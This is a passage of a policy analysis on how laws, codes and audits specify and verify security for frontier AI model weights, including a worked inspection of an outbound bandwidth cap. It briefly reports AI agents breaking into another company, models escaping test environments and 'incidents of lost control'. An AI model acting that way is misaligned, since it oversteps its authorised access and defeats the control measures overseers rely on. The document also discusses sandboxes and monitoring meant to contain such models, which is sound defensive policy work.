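Under the Code, each developer first writes a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its measures should stop. The goal has to cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given its models' current and expected abilities.

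The Code doesn't specify how strong these attackers are. One company could prepare for a lone hobbyist with $1,000 and another for ten professionals with $1 million, and both would have named a non-state attacker. A company needs to include foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to be a threat. Its measures must keep the risk from theft acceptable, which should rule out a very weak security goal, but the company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable.

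To meet the goal, the developer has to take "appropriate" measures, including those in an appendix. The appendix lists 25 objectives, each with one or more measures. The table shows eight of them, slightly simplified.

| Objective | Measure in the appendix | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy of the weights | A secure register of all devices and locations that hold them | How often to search for unrecorded copies |
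| Protect weights in storage and transport | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with keys in a Trusted Platform Module (a small security chip) | Where encryption is "appropriate" and who can use the keys |
| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate" | Whether to use it, and on which chips |
| Prevent unnecessary access | A list of authorised people and software, multifactor authentication, a check at least every six months | How many people to authorise |
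| Make it harder to send weights out | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output | The limit, and whether hardware enforces it |
| Keep out hostile applicants | Background checks on people who may get access to weights | What to check and when to repeat it |
| Stop a model from copying itself out | Sandboxes, such as virtual machines | Which connections the sandbox allows |
| Confirm that access controls work | "Frequent" simulated attacks, as appropriate | How often, by whom and with what methods |

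A company may replace any of these measures with one that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitute in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models. The appendix is therefore prescriptive by default and outcome-based for companies that use substitutes. The surrounding system is management-based because the company writes the goal, the plan and the report.

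This structure works well for a register of copies, because an inspector can easily tell whether a company has one or an equivalent. It works less well where the measure contains "as appropriate", because a company that decides against confidential computing can argue that the measure was never appropriate, and so may not need to offer a substitute.

The appendix contains only two figures. One of them, 256-bit security, refers to the number of possible keys, $2^{256}$. Even with 128 bits, an attacker who tried $10^{18}$ keys per second would need, on average,

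$$\frac{2^{127}}{10^{18}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{20}\ \text{seconds},$$

or more than five trillion years. Thieves therefore steal the key or take over the program that uses it, and a longer key hinders neither method. The other figure, the six-month check on access, affects real break-ins more. If a company removes outdated permissions only at these checks, a permission that nobody needs any more survives for about three months on average. An employee who changes jobs the day after a check keeps access for nearly six.

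The appendix omits some useful controls. It does not require two people to approve access to the weights, although Anthropic had announced such a rule two months earlier. It mentions output limits only as an example and doesn't require the company to calculate how long a theft would take. The sandbox measure addresses only models that copy themselves out, so it does not cover what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company but left their own weights in place.

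"Appropriate" still sets some standard, because signatories accept in the Code's recitals that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. RAND published its 262 controls for SL3 a year after the Code, and the AI Office could now cite them as evidence of the state of the art without changing the Code. A company could reply that a research organisation's proposal isn't established practice, so the AI Office would have a stronger case for controls that several developers already use.

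The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights. Since open models recently trailed the frontier by about four months, a model could become exempt soon after its release. The comparison concerns capabilities in general, so it is unclear how to treat a model that is weaker than an open rival overall but better at designing pathogens. An exempt model also loses the Code's protection against tampering, which its customers still need. The Act itself still applies, including the general duty to provide adequate protection.

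### The RAND level in the third draft

Four months before the final text, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) still set a minimum security level. It would have required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent".

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers to stop | Well-resourced and motivated non-state attackers, including human and AI insiders | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the company expects |
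| Minimum level | SL3 or equivalent | None |
| Stronger attackers | Higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, under further measures | Included if the company expects them |
| Role of RAND's 2024 study | Defines the minimum | An example of guidance to compare measures with |
| Protected assets | Unreleased weights, algorithmic insights, training data and training code | Models and their physical infrastructure |

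The final text mentions RAND's study in the rules for the report to the AI Office. That report must describe how far the company's measures align with international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". A company could comply by reporting that its measures fall short of SL3, provided that they meet its own Security Goal.

The draft's commitment lists algorithmic insights among the protected assets, but the final security appendix does not. The appendix's general measures, such as network access controls and software updates, would still make it harder to steal a training recipe. But the appendix does not require a company to restrict who may read the recipe, which is the main purpose of compartments.

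The experts' closing statement mentions difficult trade-offs and challenging legal constraints, but doesn't connect either to the RAND level. The texts suggest some possible reasons. The Act requires adequate protection and proportionate measures, and a single minimum could have been excessive for some models above the compute threshold. RAND also had not written a complete standard, so in March 2025 neither a company told to meet SL3 nor an inspector would have had a detailed set of controls to work from.

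The draft's principles were also in tension. Oliver and colleagues wanted measures specific enough for companies to know how to meet them, but they also wanted the text to keep up with rapid change. Referring to an outside level seems to serve both aims, but somebody still has to decide what counts as "equivalent". Companies may also have objected, since the drafters held workshops with them, but this is speculation.

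The lack of a control set no longer justifies leaving out a minimum. If the Commission revises the Code, it could require the most important SL3 controls by name instead of the level as a whole. The experts recommended a review about every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027.

Until then, signatories supply the details themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the Code's steps from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable, and has a separate section on security. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote a sample framework, based mainly on the Code, for a hypothetical developer. Such templates help smaller companies but also encourage wording that commits companies to little.

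According to CSET, developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only if a model could pose more risk than others already on the market, and then only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office receives the full documents and can compare one company's Security Goal with another's, but customers and researchers generally can't.

### A rescinded American export rule

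The most specific American rule was the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which companies never had to comply with. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, of model weights. The restrictions on weights covered closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They exempted models with published weights and any closed model less capable than the best published-weight model, much as the Code later did.

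Data centre operators who wanted to import large numbers of chips under a general authorisation had to accept security conditions, including the FedRAMP High baseline. This baseline contains more than 400 controls from NIST's catalogue and is the strictest that the American government uses for unclassified cloud services. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a prescriptive requirement without writing the controls itself, and assessors already knew how to check them.

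The borrowed baseline was written to protect government data, which can leak in a few seconds. It therefore doesn't limit outbound bandwidth, which would slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. A data centre could meet all the baseline's controls and still have an outbound connection fast enough to send a frontier model abroad in an afternoon.

In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. It objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries placed in a lower tier. Neither objection was specifically about the security conditions, which disappeared because they were part of a disputed trade policy. This is a reason to put such conditions in a separate law.

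Export controls could still bring back security requirements. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a push in Congress for stricter controls on AI chips in the year-end defence bill. Good security at the buyer's data centre would be a natural condition for an export licence, since it makes it harder for a third country to misuse the chips or steal the models on them.

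### NIST's overlays and the defence act

The AI overlays that NIST is preparing could eventually be more exact than any of these rules, but progress has been slow. NIST planned to release a first draft for public comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, then continue one use case at a time. By January 2026 it had reached only the outline for predictive AI mentioned earlier, which is not the overlay a frontier developer needs. The overlays are voluntary, so one will bind a company only if a law, contract or licence refers to it.

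The Department of Defense can use contracts in this way. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, which Congress passed in December 2025, requires the department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security requirements for the AI it buys. The framework must cover risks such as insiders, compromised suppliers, tampering and theft, and be stricter for the most capable systems. The requirements are risk-informed, in the sense used earlier, and the department decides the details.

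A government can often demand more as a buyer than as a legislator, because a company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. But a contract normally protects only what the company delivers. If a developer installs a well-guarded copy of its model for the military and keeps the same weights on ordinary servers for its other customers, a thief will target those servers. A contract could avoid this by covering every copy of a model the military relies on. The developer would then have to secure its whole business to keep one customer, and might refuse unless the contract was very large.

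### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, from early June 2026, is titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of models.

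Giving a government early access to a model may expose it before its release, when a thief would gain the most time by stealing it. The risk depends on how the government gets access. The weights can stay in the company's enclave if officials test the model through an interface, but if the company hands over a copy, the government has to protect it to the same standard on its own network.

The framework should therefore make access through an interface the default and require a written reason for any transfer of weights. Some tests, such as those for hidden behaviour, need the weights, and officials could run these tests inside the company's facility.

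Three months after the order, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI. The accord relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

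One phrase in the law names an asset that Article 55 mentions only in its recital, and covers tampering and theft, including by insiders. The law doesn't specify how capable the attackers are or what the developer must do to stop them. Because the rule is management-based, the developer sets those details in its own framework and then has to follow it.

This gives companies a reason to be vague. Suppose one developer writes that it uses industry-standard protection, and another that two people approve every access to its weights. If an employee at each company copies the weights without anyone's approval, the state can easily prove that the second developer broke its promise, while the first can argue about what the industry standard is. The penalty, up to $1 million per violation, is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. That may not outweigh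 the cost of strong security, but a company's lawyers would still consider it when they edit the framework.

California could reduce the problem by requiring developers to answer fixed questions, such as how many people can read their model weights, which class of attacker they prepare for, and how long it would take to copy a model out over the network. Developers could give sensitive answers to the state in confidence. The law would remain management-based, but a company could no longer comply by writing only in general terms.

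New York's legislature first took a somewhat stronger approach. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in 2025 called for reasonable technical, administrative and physical protections against unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors". The bill listed no specific measures, but that wording would have made it hard for a company to defend measures that stop only amateurs. The final law, negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul, instead follows California's model, in which the developer publishes its own framework. It takes effect in January 2027.

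The two laws are similar enough that companies can write one framework for both states, but the second law added little detail to the first.

### Proposals since October 2026

Congress may replace some of these state rules. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to adopt a risk-based framework, but the law firm warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

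Several of the proposals regulate the release of models more than the security of their weights. Anthropic has proposed a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. As Reuters describes the bill, poor protection of weights would not be enough by itself to block a model. The bill would also override certain state laws, such as California's.

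The American AI Security Act, which two House members from different parties introduced on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to explain the model's training and safety tests to the NSA and let the agency examine it, according to MeriTalk. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

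Those recommendations could include security controls, since a model that can help build weapons is also dangerous if stolen. The NSA knows more about state attackers than almost any other body, but it would be writing requirements one model at a time, at the end of development, when the weights have already been on the company's servers for months. A developer that received advice a few weeks before release couldn't build a shielded facility in time.

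OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes the widest coverage. It calls on governments to require developers, companies that host models, businesses that offer them to customers, and users to secure the systems they control. This would close the gap between a developer's own servers and those of its partners. However, a legal duty to secure one's systems is about as general as the AI Act's requirement of "adequate" protection, and it would apply to millions of people with very different resources.

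The proposal closest to a specification appeared anonymously in November. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with an implementation plan. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft.

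This scheme is based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Both link a hazard to a set of precautions, so a laboratory director who knows which virus the staff will handle can look up the required room, clothing and procedures. The scheme would be a clear improvement on thresholds that companies define for themselves and can rewrite, as Anthropic has done repeatedly.

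AI models fit the comparison imperfectly. A nuclear operator can measure how much radioactive material is in a building before assigning the category, and a known virus behaves much the same in every laboratory. A new model's abilities are uncertain until someone tests it, so the agencies would need a combined trigger like the one described earlier, with a provisional level that is set before training and could change based on test results.

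Six months is also very little time, given how long NIST has taken to write its overlays. The agencies could meet the deadline for the lower levels by adapting RAND's SL3 controls, which are already in a suitable form. For the highest level, where the SL5 task force still has open questions, a first edition could require only the preparatory steps described earlier.

### The rules ranked by how much they specify

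Few of these texts are both detailed and legally binding. The most detailed rule has been withdrawn, the next most detailed is voluntary, and the laws now in force let companies decide most of the specifics. The table starts with the text that specifies most about security and includes only what each text already contains.

| Rule | Who is covered | What it specifies | Form | Who fills in the detail | Status |
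|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion rule | Data centres importing chips under a general authorisation | An existing baseline of more than 400 controls, among other conditions | Prescriptive | The Commerce Department, by reference to FedRAMP | Rescinded |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers above $10^{25}$ operations that sign | 25 objectives with default measures and two figures | Mixed | The company, with the AI Office reviewing its report | Voluntary |
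| 2026 defence act | Suppliers of AI to the Department of Defense | Risks that a security framework must address | Risk-informed | The department | In force, but reaches companies through contracts |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers above $10^{25}$ operations | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Principle-based | The company, the AI Office and the courts | In force |
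| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | That the developer must describe its security practices | Management-based | The company | California in force, New York from January 2027 |
| NIST's AI overlays | Any organisation that chooses to use them | An outline for predictive AI | Prescriptive but optional | NIST, then the organisation | In preparation |
| November 2026 proposal | Developers of the most advanced models | That each hazard level must have set safeguards | Probably prescriptive | Federal agencies, within six months | Proposal |
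| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Up to 30 days of early access for the government | Voluntary framework | Federal agencies | In force |

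## Checking that the controls are in place and work

A company can buy a device that limits outgoing data, leave it switched off, and truthfully report that it has one. It can also switch the device on but set the limit too high to slow a thief. An inspector therefore has to check separately whether the control is present, whether it operates as described, and whether it would stop the attacker named in the specification.

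### What answers each question

To check that the controls are in place, an inspector reads the network diagram and the exported settings, then compares them with the machines in the building. This takes little effort, but it covers only one day, and the company wrote most of the documents.

To check whether a control works as described, the inspector needs evidence from the whole period since the last visit. Suppose staff opened the weights 1,000 times in that period, including 50 times without the required second approval. A random sample of 59 accesses would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those 50. The inspector should draw the sample from the logs of the machines that hold the weights, because the approval system has no record of anyone who bypassed it.

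Checking a sample of accesses will usually miss a single improper one, just as a small sample of Anthropic's test transcripts would probably have missed the incidents described earlier. Continuous monitoring software, which compares every access with its approval, can catch such cases but may be faulty. Mitch and colleagues report that some scanners used to check compliance in the payment card industry missed known weaknesses, and that businesses with serious flaws received certificates. An inspector can test monitoring software by planting a harmless fault for it to find.

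Attack exercises address the third question. The company or its regulator hires people to try to break in, and the result means little unless the report states their budget, their time and the access they started with. If two testers fail after a week, that does not show that the controls would stop RAND's OC3 attackers, who may be ten professionals working for months. An exercise for SL3 might give ten testers three months, an ordinary employee's laptop and password, and the goal of copying out a marked file stored beside the weights. Starting with an employee's access keeps the testers from spending all their time on the outer defences, and partly imitates an attack by a dishonest employee.

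### Why the third question is the hardest

A company that has never detected a theft may have suffered one without noticing. Let $p$ be the chance of a theft in a given year and $d$ the chance that the company would detect it. After a year with no detection, the chance that a theft happened anyway is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

If the initial estimate of the probability of theft, $p$, is 10 per cent and the detection rate, $d$, is 30 per cent, a year with no detected thefts lowers the estimate only to about 7 per cent. With a detection rate of 90 per cent, it would fall to about 1 per cent. A clean record is therefore good evidence that nothing was stolen only if the company is good at detecting thefts. An inspector can measure the detection rate by staging mock thefts.

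Attack exercises are much better at finding weaknesses than at showing that none remain. If an attacker had a 63 per cent chance of success on each attempt, three attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty. To rule out a success rate above 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, an inspector would need to see a company withstand 29 comparable and independent exercises in a row.

State attackers are even harder to imitate. At an illustrative $25,000 per person per month, the SL3 exercise would cost $750,000 in staff time, while an exercise the size of an OC4 operation, with 100 testers working for a year, would cost $30 million. Even with that budget, private testers couldn't lawfully tap a telephone network or blackmail an engineer. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to the government's testing teams. This would help, but agencies may be reluctant to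 use their best methods on a company's network.

A cheaper substitute is to give the testers what a state might already have obtained. If a state might know a secret flaw in the access control software, the testers can start with the administrator account the flaw would give them. The exercise shows whether the remaining layers hold, but not how hard it would be to reach that starting point. A careful certificate for SL4 would record the starting point and what the system withstood, without claiming that the system is secure against states.

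### Inspecting an outbound bandwidth limit

The combined rule suggested earlier required that an intruder need at least 180 days to send out a full copy of the weights, and that the limit be in hardware the protected servers can't reconfigure. Suppose the regulator tells companies to assume that a thief can shrink the weights eightfold, and the smallest covered model in the enclave takes up one terabyte. The cap for all exits together is then

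$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{8 \times 180 \times 86{,}400\ \text{seconds}} \approx 8{,}000\ \text{bytes per second}.$$

The company declares two exits, a main line and a backup, and limits each to 4 kB/s. The inspection below is illustrative.

| Evidence requested | Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network diagram and contracts for every line | Trace each cable that leaves the enclave | Two exits, as declared | An undeclared exit |
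| The company's calculation and the device settings | Send random data through all exits at once for 24 hours, with administrator rights on every server inside | No more than about 690 megabytes arrive | More arrives |
| Instructions for changing the limit | Try to raise it from inside, then cut the device's power | The limit holds, and traffic stops without power | A server can raise it, or data flows around the dead device |
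| A protected record of every change since the last visit | Compare it with the traffic totals kept by the line's operator | The totals match and never exceed the cap | A gap in the record, or traffic nobody can explain |
| Alarm rules and the staff rota | Without warning, send out a marked file slowly enough to stay under the cap | Staff investigate within the time the company's plan promises | Nobody notices |

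The test uses random data because compressed and encrypted weights look much like it, and sending real weights would be reckless. An undeclared maintenance line running at 2 kB/s would cut the time needed to copy the weights from about 180 days to 145, so the company would fail even if both declared devices worked correctly.

The record of changes may be the most important evidence, because at 4 MB/s a thief could copy out the shrunken model in less than nine hours, during a single night of maintenance. The company can disconnect a spare line and repeat the test within days, but it has to investigate an unexplained night of heavy traffic as a possible theft.

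Passing the check would show that the limit is in place and works as described. It would be only partial evidence that the limit would stop the attacker, who might, for example, use better compression or steal disks, as described earlier.

### Europe's requests for information

So far, no public body or company has mentioned a test like this one when announcing its checks. The most formal checks are the European Commission's. Its AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary, dates the requests to 29 August.

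One set of requests asked about safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring of models after release. Mondaq describes the aim as protecting models against physical, human and AI-related risks. The other set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding, although these were titled "Simple request for information". A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

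ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies replied and that the AI Office was still analysing their answers in November. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the test-environment incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and safety practices. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told ECO that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said an investigation was a possible later step.

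Two limits on the AI Office's powers matter for security. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that it would apply once such a model escapes and affects the EU market. It is less clear whether the Act would apply if a spy copied an unreleased model from an American data centre. In addition, Mondaq mentions powers to enter premises and interview people only for AI systems, the products built on models. For the models themselves, it mentions evaluations, corrective measures and restrictions on sale. The Office might therefore need a company's cooperation to measure its outbound traffic on site.

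So far, the Commission has mostly collected companies' own descriptions of their controls, which help answer the first of the three questions but do little to answer the others. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urge the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims itself.

### American audits and the White House accord

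The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 commits six companies to four layers of checks. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists them as internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord doesn't specify what the auditor must test, name any auditors or set penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

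Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls operate "as intended", so the company's own standard determines whether they work. A company that intends only to stop amateurs can pass without being able to stop anyone else. A regulator could fix this by specifying the kind of attacker that the auditor must assume. The federal government may still add detail. A new Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is due to report within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

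Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which gives companies and auditors about a year to prepare. California's approach includes a registry of auditors. A registry helps companies find an auditor and could let the state remove bad ones, but it doesn't create new auditors or set out what they should test. California is also suing OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents of lost control at the company. A lawsuit can reveal internal records, but only after something has gone wrong.

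### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Companies have moved fastest. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal tools. METR may publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), this level of access is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrower reviews and need permission to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Even METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

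OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has a six-week pilot. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering.

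OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat, where they might learn what employees worry about (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

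These evaluators mainly study how models behave and whether the company would notice if a model misbehaved. None of the four assignments at OpenAI, as ITPro describes them, covers whether someone could steal the weights. But the case for embedding evaluators also applies to theft. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, which an outsider can't examine by testing the finished product. Similarly, questioning a chatbot won't reveal how many people can copy its weights.

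In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer. This method would also suit security. An evaluator could disprove the claim that "copying our weights over the network would take at least 180 days", but not a vague statement such as "we take security seriously".

### Too few auditors, and the question of who pays

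Checking all this takes more people than the current programmes have. If an auditor needs one working day for each of the 262 controls in RAND's SL3 set, auditing 12 developers once a year would take 3,144 working days, the work of about 14 full-time auditors. A three-month exercise by ten testers at each company would occupy another 30 people for the year. A large accounting firm employs far more staff than that, but few of them know how to test an AI company's security by trying to break in.

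Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but Krell responds that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience. His comparison is a little unfair to METR, which hasn't set out to audit the whole company, but it is a good reason not to treat METR's presence as a full inspection.

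A shortage of inspectors can undermine a rule, as happened with HIPAA. FedRAMP, the approval programme for government cloud services, fell so far behind that some federal agencies used services it hadn't approved, according to Mitch and colleagues. A regulator could phase in annual audits, starting with the short list of required measures suggested earlier.

Auditors also need an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Non-profits can avoid company money if donors support them, and METR raised commitments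 of about $71 million in six months. But donations can stop, and auditing every developer each year, as a law might require, needs steadier funding. Every covered developer could instead pay a fee to the regulator, which would then choose and pay the auditor.

A company can still influence an independently funded audit through access. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators. A rule should therefore let inspectors choose whom they interview, and it should protect staff who answer honestly. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel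 for whistleblowers.

### Inspecting without creating a map for attackers

A thorough inspection report would be worth stealing because it would list every exit, alarm and unrepaired fault, and it may be easier to steal from the auditor than from the developer. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that held the security plans of several laboratories would attract much more capable attackers.

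The best way to keep an inspection from exposing a company's weaknesses is to keep the detailed findings on site. Inspectors can work on the company's machines inside its secure area, leave their notes there, and take away only their conclusions. Different people can inspect the network, the building and the staff rules, so that no single inspector could reveal everything. But weaknesses often involve more than one of these areas, such as a network cable that runs through an unguarded room, so at least one trusted person still has to see all the findings.

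That person could be an assessor with a government security clearance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's unpublished tests of models' hacking abilities. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decisions. The proposal concerns tests of models, but such centres could equally well inspect security controls.

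Assessors with security clearances would reduce the risk of leaks but cause some delay. They are less convincing to a foreign government or a sceptical public, because the centres work for the same departments that may want the model. Pairing them with an evaluator who has no government contract would help, if that person could also get a clearance.

### How much to publish

Keeping everything secret protects good defences, but it also hides bad inspections. The news site Semafor, writing about the government's unpublished tests, points out that nobody accepts secret safety tests for medicines or cars, though it also thinks some of what the government learns about hacking is worth keeping private. With security controls, the result can be separated from the details, so disclosure can be tiered to give each reader as much as they need. For the bandwidth limit, the tiers could look like this.

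| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Who ran the test and when, their starting access, whether the company met the 180 days, and what the inspectors could not check |
| The regulator | Measured rates, the number of exits, unrepaired faults and the deadlines for fixing them |
| Cleared assessors, on site only | Cable routes, device settings and alarm thresholds |

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports already work somewhat like this. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it tried to mark where unpublished evidence had influenced its conclusions. Readers can't check that evidence, but they know that it exists and that METR has seen it.

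The arrangement depends on who decides what to remove. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals are justified. At OpenAI, Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain the limits of its work, but OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence Apollo shows. A law could combine the better parts of both agreements. It could fix the categories for removal, let reviewers object in public, and have a regulator read the full text and settle disputes.

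Faults need separate treatment, because publishing one before it is fixed helps attackers, and never publishing it lets the company neglect it. A rule could keep a fault confidential until the company fixes it, for at most 90 days. If the repair takes longer, the regulator could publish only that the company has missed the deadline for fixing a serious fault.

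## Why international frameworks recommend controls without specifying them

Since 2023, governments have used several international texts to ask AI developers for security. These texts cover the right subjects, such as access to model weights and dishonest employees, but contain almost nothing that an inspector could measure. Some of the reasons appear in the texts, and others have to be inferred. Nuclear security, product certification and card payments show that detailed international standards are possible, though each field had advantages that AI only partly shares.

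### The security clauses

Action 6 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, agreed in 2023, covers weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The G7 asks developers to keep weights "in an appropriately secure environment with limited access". It also asks for a programme to detect insider threats, consistent with the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. This standard varies by company, so a company with poor protection for its trade secrets may protect its weights no better.

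At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, agreed to voluntary commitments. According to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), they promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights, which a company could do with a very small investment. They also promised to explain in their own safety frameworks how they would put "robust security controls" in place. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

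The British and American cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA, wrote their 2023 guidelines for secure AI system development with 21 other agencies and ministries (Security Magazine, *DHS CISA release joint guidelines for secure AI system development*). The guidelines, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published, advise developers to protect models by "implementing standard cybersecurity best practices" and by controlling what users can extract through queries. They are more specific about tampering, advising developers to compute hashes or signatures for model files as soon as training ends and share them so that others can check their copies.

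ETSI, a European standards organisation, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a standard, with a companion document on how to assess whether a company conforms. The standard lists what developers "shall" do, including keeping separate environments for development. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 72 trackable items in an earlier version. But ETSI requires only "proportionate protections" for confidential weights. Businesses that run AI systems may also consider the cost of a control and their own "corporate risk tolerance", although the public may be much less willing than the business to accept a theft.

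### The texts of 2026

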